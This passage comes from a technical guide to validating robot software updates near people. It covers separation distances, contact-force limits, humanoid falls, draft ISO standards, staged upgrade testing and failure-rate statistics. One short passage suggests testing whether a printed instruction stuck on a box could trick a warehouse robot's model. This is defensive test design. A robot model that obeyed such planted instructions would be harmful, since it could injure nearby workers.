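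Closer tracking can reduce the distance a robot must keep from people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites methods that calculate every position the robot and the person could reach before the robot stops. If the person's pose is measured continuously, the robot can keep working when someone is only about 0.2 metres away. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a method that predicts the smallest gap between the robot and the person while the robot brakes. It assumes that the person's acceleration is constant, rather than their speed as in the older calculation. A control barrier function is a mathematical condition that the robot's commands must satisfy for it to stay in a safe state.

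People speed up and slow down unevenly, and the method in the 2026 paper relies on the allowance $C$ to cover the resulting error. An engineer who adopts the method but keeps an old value of $C$ may therefore have too little margin. At 0.2 metres, there is also almost no margin if a sensor misses an arm or reports it late.

### Limits on contact

Where people may touch a moving robot, ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure on each region of the body, with maximum values listed in Annex A. The robot's permitted speed depends on these values and on its mass and shape. The engineer has to work out which body regions the robot could hit. A low gripper would mostly endanger a standing worker's legs, but it might be level with a kneeling worker's face.

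A simplified calculation shows how mass affects speed. Suppose that part of a robot with mass $m$ hits somebody who is against a shelf and cannot move back, and that the body there acts like a spring of stiffness $k$. If all of the energy of motion goes into compressing the spring, then $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = F^2/2k$, and the highest speed that keeps the force below $F_{\max}$ is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{mk}}$$

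With invented values of 150 newtons for the force limit, 30,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness and 10 kilograms for the moving arm, the top speed is 0.27 m/s. A 5-kilogram box in the gripper lowers it to 0.22 m/s. A motor that kept pushing after contact would add to the force, so the real speed limit would be lower.

Pressure needs a separate limit from force because the same force exerts more pressure through a smaller contact area. A force of 100 newtons exerts 1 newton per square centimetre through a flat box face of 100 square centimetres, but 200 newtons per square centimetre through a corner of half a square centimetre. A robot can pass a force test with a padded gripper and still exceed the pressure limit when it picks up a box with hard corners, so the tester has to include the objects the robot will actually handle.

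ISO wrote these limits for workplaces, so a developer cannot assume they are also safe for customers in a shop. The developer would need other evidence that 0.2 m/s is slow enough for a two-year-old, whose head may be level with the gripper.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Because a humanoid needs power to stay upright, a safeguard that cuts the power can turn a small fault into a fall.

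Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of the Oregon company's humanoid robot, Digit, that had a safety controller outside its body. When communication between the controller and the robot failed, the robot fell over, so the safeguard created a risk that the engineers had not previously accounted for. Agility later moved the controller on board and added a *category 1 stop*, which brings the machine to a controlled standstill before cutting the power. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, when someone presses Digit's emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling.

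That solution makes the separation distance harder to calculate. Ding and colleagues point out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and where it is in its stride. A robot with one foot in the air may have to finish the step, perhaps towards the person it is meant to avoid. The researchers therefore used the longest stopping time they measured, restricted the robot's route and speed, and presented the result as a bound rather than a certified distance.

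If a humanoid walks towards a worker at 1.0 m/s and needs a full second to stop, the separation distance rises from 1.45 to 2.71 metres, with the same reaction time and allowances as version 8. The formula also has no term for falling. Digit 5, Agility's newest model, is nearly six feet tall and weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms), according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). If it fell full length, it could hit someone about 1.8 metres away. With a centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, it would release roughly 1,100 joules, compared with 5 joules for a 10-kilogram arm moving at 1 m/s. A site that relies on separation would have to keep people out of both the area the robot could walk into and the area where it could fall.

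### Draft standards for balancing and service robots

None of three existing standards fully covers balancing robots in factories. According to BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving about, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels.

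In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. It still needed a wider ISO comment period and vote, then final approval. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, gives a July 2025 start and a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. In September 2025 Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International gave a similar estimate, expecting humanoid standards to take another 18 to 36 months (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*).

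The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it covers only the robot itself. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into particular applications. Until that part exists, integrators will have no dedicated standard for installing a balancing robot at a specific site.

The relevant standard for a shop or a home is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covered personal care robots and, according to BSI, was written with little experience of such robots in real use. The new edition covers service robots more broadly, including commercial ones, and considers the conditions for physical contact with people. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a final draft awaiting formal approval, much closer to publication than ISO 25785-1.

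Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision leaves out the hardest part. Lee acknowledges that the standard specifies limits on impacts, but says it has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement mechanisms for hazards that arise from the way people and robots affect each other.

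A robot might turn suddenly in a hallway and startle an elderly resident, who steps backwards and falls. This can happen even if the robot touches nobody and keeps every required distance. Lee wants developers to test whether a robot is safe for all the kinds of people it will meet, and notes that older adults have little say in the groups that write the standard.

Lee also doubts that developers can solve the problem by narrowing the permitted setting. In his view, a humanoid that is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults is not really a domestic humanoid. This objection is mainly about usefulness, and a developer could still release a version for homes without children and learn from it, if someone could enforce that condition when children visit. Enforcement would be difficult in an ordinary home, so Lee's objection is stronger there than in a warehouse with badge-controlled doors.

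### Digit with and without barriers

Agility's robots show how a company can move from one human-presence class to another, and how far its public statements can go beyond what outside bodies have approved. According to *Built for the Real World*, which Agility published before launching Digit 5, every Digit in the field worked behind physical barriers that kept employees away. The company was aiming for "cooperative safety", in which a robot and people share a space without barriers but stay a safe distance apart.

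"Cooperative safety" is easy to confuse with "collaborative". In an interview with Tech Briefs, Agility's Melonee Wise used "collaborative" for a person and a robot that can touch the same object at the same time. Cooperative safety is therefore closer to separation monitoring than to force limiting, and a robot that achieves it may still be unsafe to touch.

Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work safely alongside people, on 15 September 2026. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, gave the commercial reason for this design in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), saying that a customer cannot install 150 robots if each needs its own 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure.

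| | Earlier Digits | Digit 5, as described at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People nearby | Kept out by barriers | Designed to work near people without barriers |
| Response to a person | Stop on command or after a fault | Detects people, then stops, sits or moves out of the way |
| Warnings | None described | Lights or other visual signals, and sounds, before it moves |
| Safety controller | Outside the robot at first, later on board | Independent of the main software |
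| Largest load | About 35 pounds (16 kg) | 50 pounds (23 kg) |
| Availability | In use at customers' sites | Early access from mid-2027, wider release late that year |

The right-hand column describes a design, and Claims Journal's report of the Digit 5 launch mentions no certification. While Digit still had to stay in a work cell, Agility's Peggy Johnson told ITPro that no humanoid was certified to operate outside a protected area (*Can robots work safely alongside humans?*). The standard for such robots was still a draft in June 2026, so an assessor could not yet certify Digit 5 against a published version.

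Part of a robot can be certified sooner than the whole robot, but the certificate covers less. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a safety controller on an earlier Digit that provides safety functions at *performance level* d. These levels run from a to e and grade how reliably a safety function works when needed. Ding and colleagues aimed for level e in their sensors and controller, but didn't claim it for the complete humanoid. A buyer of Digit 5 should ask whether a certificate covers every step from detecting a person to standing still without falling.

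Agility says its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. The robots worked behind barriers, so those hours are useful evidence about wear and software faults but weak evidence about behaviour beside people. Digit 5 also has new legs and carries more weight, so it counts as a new version for stopping distance.

The company has also added protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics that includes a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot immediately, and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. In a warehouse, an outside sensor could warn of a worker approaching from behind a rack before the robot's cameras could detect them. The developer would then have to include the outside system in the approved version, or at least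 in the conditions of approval, because the same Digit would be less safe without it.

### A rule based on injury

The United States already ties permission to human presence and possible injury in its rules for small drones. Subpart D of Part 107, in the federal aviation regulations, sorts flights over people into four categories. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, sets out these limits:

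| Category | Limit on the drone | Limit on flying over people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 0.55 pounds (250 g), with everything attached | Sustained flight over open-air gatherings only with remote identification |
| 2 | Injury less severe than from 11 foot-pounds (15 J) | The same as Category 1 |
| 3 | Injury less severe than from 25 foot-pounds (34 J) | No open-air gatherings. Elsewhere, only over restricted sites where people have notice, or without sustained flight over anyone unprotected |
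| 4 | An airworthiness certificate | As the approved flight manual or the regulator allows |

The energy limits are based on impact from a rigid object, so a drone that crumples on impact may carry more energy and still qualify. Drones in the first three categories must also have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. Category 3 permits more severe injury than Category 2 but has stricter rules on who may be underneath.

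These thresholds still apply under the eCFR text that includes the May 2026 amendments to aviation law. A separate set of rules, Part 108, would cover drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight, but CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes it as a complement to Part 107. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

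The drone limits offer a useful comparison for a warehouse robot, although nobody has to apply them to one. The shop-floor description allows version 8 to carry 2 kilograms at a height of up to 1.2 metres. A box dropped from there would hit the floor with about 24 joules, which is between the limits for Categories 2 and 3. A cardboard box may do less damage than a rigid object with the same energy, but a small child is easier to injure than an adult. Keeping the energy below 15 joules at that height would require a load limit of about 1.25 kilograms.

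For Categories 2 and 3, the maker must show compliance by testing, analysis or inspection, using a method the Federal Aviation Administration has accepted. It must also tell the pilot which modifications can be made without losing eligibility. A drone may qualify for several categories with different modes or configurations, as long as the pilot cannot switch between them by accident. Similarly, Version 8 could have a slow mode for the shop and a faster one for the aisle, with a lock that stops an attendant from choosing the aisle mode while customers are nearby.

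## Trying out a new version in stages

The limits calculated for version 8 depend on assumptions, for example that the arm can brake from 1.0 m/s to a standstill in 0.4 seconds and that the sensors detect a kneeling worker. The developer should test these where a mistake does little harm before relying on them near people. A sensible order has six stages:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | What sends version 8 back |
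|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility checks | Changed commands, new permissions, no way back to version 7 | Faults in anything the developer did not declare or measure | The warehouse software cannot call it, or no rule covers a risky movement |
| Simulation | Failures across thousands of box positions, light levels and sensor faults | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as a worn suction cup | It picks faster but has more near misses |
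| Shadow running | How its choices differ from version 7's on real inputs | What its own movements would have led to | It proposes movements outside the aisle's limits |
| Space without people | Real braking, grip and contact force | How people react to it | It needs longer to stop than the separation distance allows |
| Supervised work near people | Whether trained workers can work around it | How people behave without a supervisor | It touches someone, or the supervisor has to prevent a collision |
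| Limited live use | Less common faults, wear, changes in workers' habits | Very rare faults, and problems at other sites | It performs worse than version 7 or leaves its permitted conditions |

Shadow running comes before the fenced cell because it can be done in the real aisle, with workers present, while version 7 still controls the arm. If version 8 fails at any stage, the corrected software is a new version and starts again from the compatibility checks. The developer does not need to repeat tests whose results the correction cannot have changed.

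### Compatibility checks

In the staged upgrade framework that Qin and colleagues tried out on a simulated arm, a candidate first goes through four checks against the system it would join:

- *Interface*: can the existing planning software call the new version without changes? The check compares inputs, outputs, required starting conditions and software dependencies. A failure means rejection.
- *Policy*: do the current rules still constrain what the version can do, in this setting and with this level of authority? A failure means rejection or human review.
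- *Behaviour*: does the version act much as the old one did? The check compares success, duration, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries. A failure keeps the candidate in isolated tests.
- *Recovery*: if the version fails, will the monitor notice, and can the system stop safely or restore the old version? A weak result leads to more shadow running, or to use with rollback ready.

A high score on one check cannot make up for a failure on another. The results lead to one of the five decisions described earlier: reject, sandbox, shadow, activate or rollback-review.

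The policy check depends on the setting, so the same version can pass it for use in a simulator and fail it for use in a shop. Suppose version 8 sometimes saves time by swinging a box across the aisle at head height. That movement needs no approval in a simulator, but it is high-risk near customers, so the rules might forbid it or require a person to approve it each time. The thresholds are also stricter in a shared space, where fewer anomalies are acceptable.

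The behaviour and recovery checks can catch problems that a runtime gate would miss. Qin and colleagues describe an updated grasping skill that grips 40 per cent harder and skips the step that lines up the gripper. It succeeds more often, and the runtime gate allows it because each grip stays below the force limit. But anomalies rise from 5 to 18 per cent of attempts, and the rollback procedure relied on the skipped step.

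The researchers tested the checks on 18 good updates and 24 faulty ones for three skills: grasping, aligning and placing. The checks accepted all the good updates and blocked 18 of the faulty ones. The six that got through were borderline, such as one that raised the anomaly rate by 0.04 when the limit was 0.05. The checks caught every faulty update when the thresholds were 10 per cent stricter, but only 37.5 per cent when they were 10 per cent looser. These results probably overstate how well the checks work, because the researchers designed the faults to violate the same four kinds of compatibility that the checks test.

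The interface check also relies mostly on each version's manifest, a machine-readable description of what the software needs and does, which can be wrong. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), four of the same researchers audited a related system. Its documentation described four skill modules that each handled one phase of a task, but the code had trained all four on the whole task. A function for learning from demonstrations had never run. The developer of version 8 should therefore run the software, log which permissions and commands it uses, and compare the log with the manifest.

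### Simulation

A simulator can run thousands of picks overnight and repeat the ones that fail. The tests should include ordinary tasks, disturbances such as noisy sensors and delayed commands, and attempts to make the robot exceed its permissions. Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, has shown how to use digital replicas to test whether a surgical robot can handle unfamiliar situations, according to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms before moving them* (2026).

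A replica only needs the details that affect the task. Kim (2026), in *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics*, proposes a model of a hospital ward that covers doorway widths, equipment positions, busy routes and staffing patterns. That is enough for a robot that fetches supplies, whereas a surgical robot needs an accurate model of the patient's anatomy. Kim also starts with a simple environment and adds moving obstacles and staff only after the robot has coped without them. For version 8, the replica should include the width of the aisle, the routes of the pallet trucks and the condition of the boxes. If every simulated box is rigid and clean, the simulation will never reproduce the suction gripper losing its hold on a torn one.

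The developer also needs a rule for deciding whether version 8 did well enough. In the skill-module study, Qin and colleagues tested one such rule with two simulated arms that learned to fit a peg into a hole. The candidate and the current version each made 30 fresh attempts, and the candidate passed if its average score was no more than 10 per cent below the current version's. In each of four runs, the researchers damaged three candidates by adding random noise to their model weights.

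The gate rejected all 12 candidates that the researchers had damaged with noise. This was almost certain in advance, because they had chosen enough noise to lower scores by 16 to 36 per cent. The more useful result is that the gate also rejected 22.5 per cent of the candidates without added noise. The rates in the four runs were 0, 0, 40 and 50 per cent. Nobody knows how many of these rejected candidates were sound, since ordinary training can also make a robot worse. A developer can therefore use the figure to estimate how many updates such a gate may hold back, but not how often it is wrong to do so.

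Training adds more uncertainty. The researchers trained the same system three times with identical settings but different random seeds, and its best success rate ranged from 23.3 to 73.3 per cent. If the developer retrains version 8, even with nothing else changed, tests on the earlier copy are weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

Testers should count completed tasks as well as rule violations. In the skill-module study, researchers sent deliberately unsafe commands to a safety filter between the skills and the motors. On five one-armed tasks, the filter cut violations by 98 to 100 per cent, largely by stopping the robot. The researchers had placed a no-go zone in the middle of the work area, and the filter replaced every command with zero whenever the arm came within 8 centimetres of it. Across six tasks, the filter discarded 75 to 100 per cent of commands, and the robot completed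 none of the tasks.

It is hard to tell from this experiment how much useful work the filter prevents, because the robot completed nothing on five of the six tasks with the filter on or off. On the sixth, which used two arms, success fell from 2 per cent to zero with the filter on. The filter removed only 35 per cent of violations on that task because it monitored just one arm. For version 8, the tester should report both the number of boxes moved and the number of violations, and confirm that the filter lets the robot follow a path already known to be safe.

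### Shadow running

During shadow running, version 8's commands go only to a log. Software compares the logged commands with version 7's and flags any that would break a rule. The developer should run version 8 on a separate processor, or at least check that it doesn't slow version 7 down.

Real inputs arrive late, out of order or incomplete, and a tidy simulation may not reproduce this. In the upgrade study, Qin and colleagues found an average of 24 cases per run in the sandbox where a candidate drifted towards breaking a rule, along with 18 timeouts and 6 recovery faults. Shadow running found 17 more cases of drift and 8 cases of unstable retrying, a fault that the sandbox never exposed. Overall, 40 per cent of the faults detected before activation appeared only in shadow running. The "live" inputs in this experiment also came from a simulator, so the proportion in a real aisle could be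 quite different.

Shadow running is better at testing single decisions than long sequences. Suppose version 8 would take the left-hand box and version 7 takes the right-hand one. The next camera image shows the shelf as version 7 left it, so the developer cannot tell from the log whether version 8's choice would have made the stack fall. The developer can copy the situation into a simulator and let version 8 continue there, but the result again depends on the simulator.

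Qin and colleagues also estimated what would happen without each stage:

| Stage removed | Unsafe activations | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.7% |
| Sandbox | 12.5% | 66.5% |
| Shadow running | 6.2% | 67.2% |
| Recovery check | 4.0% | 67.5% |
| Monitoring after activation | 10.4% | 66.8% |
| Rollback | 8.3% | 66.2% |
| All except the interface and policy checks | 16.7% | 65.8% |

An unsafe activation here is a version that went into use and then behaved unsafely. Task success barely changes from row to row, so a developer who tracked only success would not notice that a missing stage mattered. The researchers recalculated most of these figures from recorded data. When they reran two of the variants, the results differed by less than two percentage points.

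### Staged and immediate upgrades compared

The main experiment in the upgrade study compared three ways of handling updates over six rounds, with 15 random seeds. One system never changed, one replaced its skills as soon as a new version appeared, and one put each candidate through the stages. In the last round, the results were:

| | No upgrades | Immediate replacement | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
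| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Attempts that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The safety difference between immediate and staged upgrades is large and statistically significant. The 60 per cent figure averages very different runs. Its standard deviation of 49 points matches what nine runs with an unsafe version and six without would produce. The rate had reached 100 per cent in the fourth round, so the risk depended heavily on which candidate arrived.

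The benefit of upgrading is less clear. Qin and colleagues conclude that staged upgrades keep most of the improvement, but staging gained 1.9 percentage points over never upgrading, about a quarter of the 7.4 points gained by immediate replacement. The runs varied enough that the 1.9-point gain could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence against installing every update immediately, but weak evidence that a site with a satisfactory version 7 should move to version 8 at all.

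The researchers also tested their profile for spaces shared with people, along with profiles for simulation and for a real robot. The tests involved no people, simulated or real. The shared-space profile applied stricter thresholds and approval rules to the same simulated arm. All three profiles blocked every faulty candidate. The paper also lists "false accept" rates of 54.4 per cent for simulation, 58.9 for the real robot and 64.4 for the shared space. These figures cannot be false accepts if no faulty candidate got through, and the researchers interpret them as a sign that stricter profiles reject more good candidates.

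On that reading, the shared-space profile rejected more good updates than the simulation profile without catching any more bad ones. The stricter thresholds might help with faults that are harder to detect, but the looser ones caught every fault in this experiment. The experiment shows that a gate can accept an update for one setting and reject it for another, but not whether the stricter thresholds would protect anyone in a shared space.

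The published code is a better starting point for repeating the work than the paper's description of its method, which gives five seeds and eight rounds instead of 15 and six. The early stages (checks, sandbox and shadow running) together took two to five seconds per candidate in the physics simulator, so computing time is no reason to skip them.

### A space without people

Version 8 first moves a real arm in the fenced cell. The tester should start with light boxes at low speed, then increase the load and speed separately, so that the cause of any fault is easier to find. The most important measurement is version 8's worst-case stopping time. If version 8 stops too slowly, the developer can correct the software or lower the arm's top speed, and either change produces a new version.

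The tester should also use the cell to practise going back to version 7. In the upgrade study's simulator, rollback instantly restored the arm's earlier state, which is impossible with a real arm. The tester should therefore trigger a rollback with a box half out of the shelf, with the suction on, and in mid-swing. If version 7 cannot bring the arm to a safe position from any one of these states, the tester should send version 8 back.

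Testing in an empty cell can give false confidence because nobody blocks the cameras, leaves a trolley in the way or reaches for a falling box. Before removing the fence, the tester needs to run tests with substitutes for the people who would do these things.

### Testing with stand-ins for people

A tester can move a dummy on a trolley across the robot's path repeatedly at a chosen speed. To check the limit for aisle 4, the tester could pull the dummy towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the gripper approaches at 0.5 m/s. The formula in the previous section gives a separation distance of 0.93 metres for these speeds. If the robot reacts at that distance and has stopped 0.3 seconds later, the stopping time used in the formula for this lower speed, about 35 centimetres should remain between them, which is the allowance for sensing and position errors. A smaller gap means that those errors or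 a slow stop have used part of that allowance.

The dummies should vary in height, clothing and posture, and include a kneeling adult, a small child and someone half hidden by a pallet. A camera system trained to recognise people may treat a stiff plastic figure differently from a person, so the tester should compare how reliably it detects the dummies with how reliably it detected real workers during shadow running. If it detects the dummies more reliably, the trolley tests will make the robot look safer than it is.

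Old medical training manikins may be a cheap source of test dummies. Zary, Alfroukh and Alali (2026) describe their hardware in *Retired medical simulation manikins as a development platform for physically assistive robots*, which uses them as bodies for new robots. Manikins have human proportions and a flexible covering, which suits detection tests, but the covering can become sticky or brittle with age. Their built-in sensors are limited to specific measurements, such as the depth of chest compressions, so a tester needs a separate force gauge to measure how hard a robot hits.

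A gauge for this purpose has a spring and a soft pad that match the stiffness of a body part. The tester fixes it against a shelf, as if someone were trapped there, and lets the robot run into it. A thin pressure-sensitive sheet on the pad shows whether a box corner concentrates the force. With the invented values from the previous section, a 10-kilogram arm carrying a 2-kilogram box at 0.2 m/s should produce about 120 newtons, below the assumed limit of 150. A much higher reading would suggest that the motors kept pushing after contact.

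The tester should repeat the measurement with the base moving. The shop-floor description allows the base to move at 0.3 m/s and the arm at 0.2 m/s. If both move in the same direction at those speeds, the same calculation gives 300 newtons, twice the limit, and including the mass of the base would raise the force further. Version 8 would then need a rule that stops the arm while the base drives, or a lower maximum for their combined speed.

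Volunteers can help test a new version before they share a space with the robot. One method is to mark out a copy of aisle 4 on the floor next to the fenced cell and track people with sensors as they walk through it. Software shifts their positions by a few metres, so the robot reacts as though they were beside it. If version 8 fails to stop, the arm hits no one. Similarly, in Kim's proposal, nurses use virtual reality to demonstrate tasks, correct the robot's path, label unsafe actions and decide when it should ask for help.

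These methods show how people move around the robot, but volunteers who know that nothing can hit them may take more or fewer risks than usual. The next step is to place a small number of adults near the real robot at reduced speed, with a technician at the stop button. The volunteers should be briefed on the risks first and be free to leave at any time. For trials that involve touch, Zary and colleagues require ethics approval in advance, supervised sessions and a working emergency release.

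Briefed adults are poor substitutes for the public because they know where to stand and expect the robot to move, while a customer may be looking at a phone. A developer also cannot use children to test whether the robot is safe around them. Most of the evidence about contact on the shop floor has to come from child-sized dummies and gauges, which is a good reason to keep an attendant close by and start at very low speeds.

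### Supervised work near people

In aisle 4, version 8 would now work on night shifts with trained staff and a supervisor. The supervisor's presence can hide faults. If the supervisor stops the arm just before it reaches a worker, the log may show a shift without a collision. The developer should count the stop as a failure of version 8, because the test is meant to show what the robot does without help.

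Safety around workers also depends on how the robot fits into their job. Kim's criteria for moving a nursing robot out of simulation include whether it suits the workflow, recovers from interruptions, asks for help at the right times and stays out of the way of patient care. In the warehouse, workers might start squeezing past version 8 because it blocks the quickest route, or ignore its warning sound because it goes off all night. A faster robot that causes either problem should go back to an earlier stage, even if it never touches anyone. Kim requires explicit sign-off at each gate and a return to an earlier stage when performance drops, but this proposal still needs testing.

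Robots that touch patients need smaller steps. Zary and colleagues divide their plan by the kind of contact:

| What the robot does | Evidence needed before the next step |
|---|---|
| Talks to people | Weeks of reliable operation without an attendant |
| Senses posture and movement without contact | Accuracy, delay and fault detection within set limits |
| Touches people but supports no weight | Force and pressure within limits adjusted for the users, and a working emergency release |
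| Steadies someone who is standing | Stability under the worst expected push, with tested limits on load |
| Supports part of someone's weight | Certified load transfer and long-term acceptance, as the final requirement |

The force limits start from ISO/TS 15066, but the researchers consider it insufficient for older or frail people. Each new kind of contact counts as a new intended use, so approval for one step does not carry over to the next. So far they have built only the talking robot, a receptionist in Dubai called Badr. Visitors' willingness to ask it for directions is weak evidence of whether patients would let it hold them up.

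A six-gate framework for healthcare robots, published in *npj Health Systems*, covers safety checks throughout a robot's life and pays particular attention to cyberattacks. *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) reports that the researchers treat encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs as the minimum. They also want testers to try to trick the robot's model with misleading text, images and audio. Filters should cover every kind of input the robot receives and judge what it means, since a list of blocked words is easy to get around.

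A warehouse robot may need the same tests. If version 8 reads labels, someone could try to trick it by sticking a printed instruction on a box. The tester should try this in simulation and again in the fenced cell, before a successful trick could injure anyone.

The healthcare researchers' clearest example of an autonomous medical robot comes from a test on stand-ins for patients. SRT-H, a language-guided surgical system, carried out the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. This is evidence that the system can do those steps on real tissue, but the breathing and bleeding of a living patient would need separate tests.

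*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) recommends considering what happens when a robot fails before allowing it to act near patients. Staff should be able to detect the failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat its effects, and the possible harm should have a limit. If an action doesn't meet these conditions, the hospital restricts it, redesigns it or refuses permission, however well the robot performs on average. The idea still needs empirical support, but it is easy to apply to version 8. Nobody can interrupt the fall once a box slips from the gripper, so the developer can only limit the harm beforehand, by keeping the load light and the lift low.

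### Limited live use

In the last trial stage, the site might run version 8 on one robot, in one aisle, for part of each night. The trial should include some ordinary busy shifts, since a month of quiet ones is little evidence of how version 8 will perform on a delivery day. The developer needs to decide in advance which results will mean returning to version 7, because people who want the new version to succeed may otherwise explain away a bad night.

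Rollback does not always work. In the upgrade study, Qin and colleagues put new versions into use and then disturbed the system with sensor noise, delayed motors or unfamiliar object positions. Rollback restored safe operation in 79.8 per cent of cases according to the paper's summary, and 79.6 per cent according to its results table. It failed about one time in five even though the tests ran in a simulator, where the old state came back instantly.

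The system also has to detect when it should roll back. The skill-module study used a rule that restored the old version when performance fell more than 15 per cent below the median of the last three rounds. Qin and colleagues report that the rule caught nine of 12 damaged versions and raised no false alarms. All three misses came in a single run, where performance fell by between 6 and 13.4 per cent, too little to trigger the rule. When the researchers damaged versions with less than half as much noise, the rule was never triggered because the losses stayed below the threshold.

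A relative rule like this could let version 8 drop slightly more boxes than version 7 for months. For anything that can injure someone, the site should also set a fixed limit, such as switching back to version 7 as soon as one box falls outside the marked floor area.

The gate in the same study protected the robot's performance better. Performance showed no systematic drop when damaged candidates appeared, whereas without the gate those candidates reached use and reduced performance by an average of 14.5 per cent. Most recovered after about one more round of training, but the robot could hit a worker before then. The live trial should therefore be used to find faults that the earlier stages could not show. Version 7 should stay installed on the robot, and the switch back to it should have its own recent test.

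## How much evidence a setting requires

A month of limited live use without an accident is encouraging. Whether it is enough depends on how bad an accident could be and how much of that month version 8 spent near people. The developer should set a target failure rate for each kind of harm, then calculate how much failure-free operation would support that rate.

### Setting a target for each kind of harm

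A target failure rate is the highest frequency of a given harm that the developer and the site operator will accept. For aisle 4, they might agree on these invented targets:

| Harm | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free hours near people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Box dropped inside the marked floor area | 1 in 100 hours | 300 |
| Injury that needs first aid | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| Injury that keeps someone off work | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million |
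| Death | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million |

Each figure in the last column is three times the hours in the middle column, which follows from the statistics of failure-free trials. A trial could realistically support only the first target. For the others, the developer needs different evidence, such as force measurements showing that a contact is too weak to cause a serious injury.

A rate is easier to judge when converted into events per year. Five robots that each spend 500 hours a year near people would meet the second target if they caused one first-aid injury every four years. A thousand such robots could meet it while causing 50 such injuries a year. Each worker's risk per hour is the same in both cases, but the developer may want a stricter target for the larger fleet, partly because one faulty update could affect every robot at once.

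The developer also has to define a failure before the trial, and a definition based only on contact or force is too narrow. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a robot that leaves a blanket on a space heater or hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Version 8 might similarly put bleach next to an ammonia cleaner without touching anybody. The harm from such mistakes can come long after the robot acts, so the site could inspect the shelves the next day before counting a shift as failure-free.

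### Counting failure-free trials

Suppose each pick has a probability $p$ of a harmful failure. If the picks are independent, the chance of $n$ clean picks in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, the tester needs a clean run so long that a robot with that failure probability would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

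Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2. The tester therefore needs 2,995 clean picks.

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the number of failure-free trials needed is roughly $3/p$. After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$. This approximation works well for more than about 30 trials. It also works with hours of operation in place of trials if failures occur at a constant rate.

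"95% confidence" in a bound on a robot's failure rate means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in testing would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. It does not mean that the robot has a 95% chance of being safe.

The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the setting, that each has the same chance of failure, that one result does not affect another, and that somebody notices every failure. A thousand picks of one dry box would give the calculation enough trials but reveal little about picking damp boxes.

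The failure rate may also change during a trial, perhaps because workers learn to keep clear. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, describes a simple check that compares the gaps between failures. Its example has failures after 22, 58, 71, 156 and 225 hours. They seem to be getting rarer, since the later gap is longer in seven of the ten possible pairs of gaps, but it would take at least nine to show an improvement with 95% confidence.

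A version has to fail much less often than the permitted rate to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 picks, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 picks without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

A tester can reduce this problem by allowing one failure, but must include this allowance in the plan before the trial starts. STAT T&E COE (2013), a test-planning centre for the US Department of Defense, gives the example of a drone that must average at least 100 hours between failures. Under its "three times rule", the testers fly the drone for 300 hours and accept no more than one failure, which gives 80% confidence. With the same allowance, 95% confidence would require 474 hours. Even under the 300-hour plan, a drone that averaged 200 hours between failures would fail the test 44% of the time.

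### Counting only the hours near people

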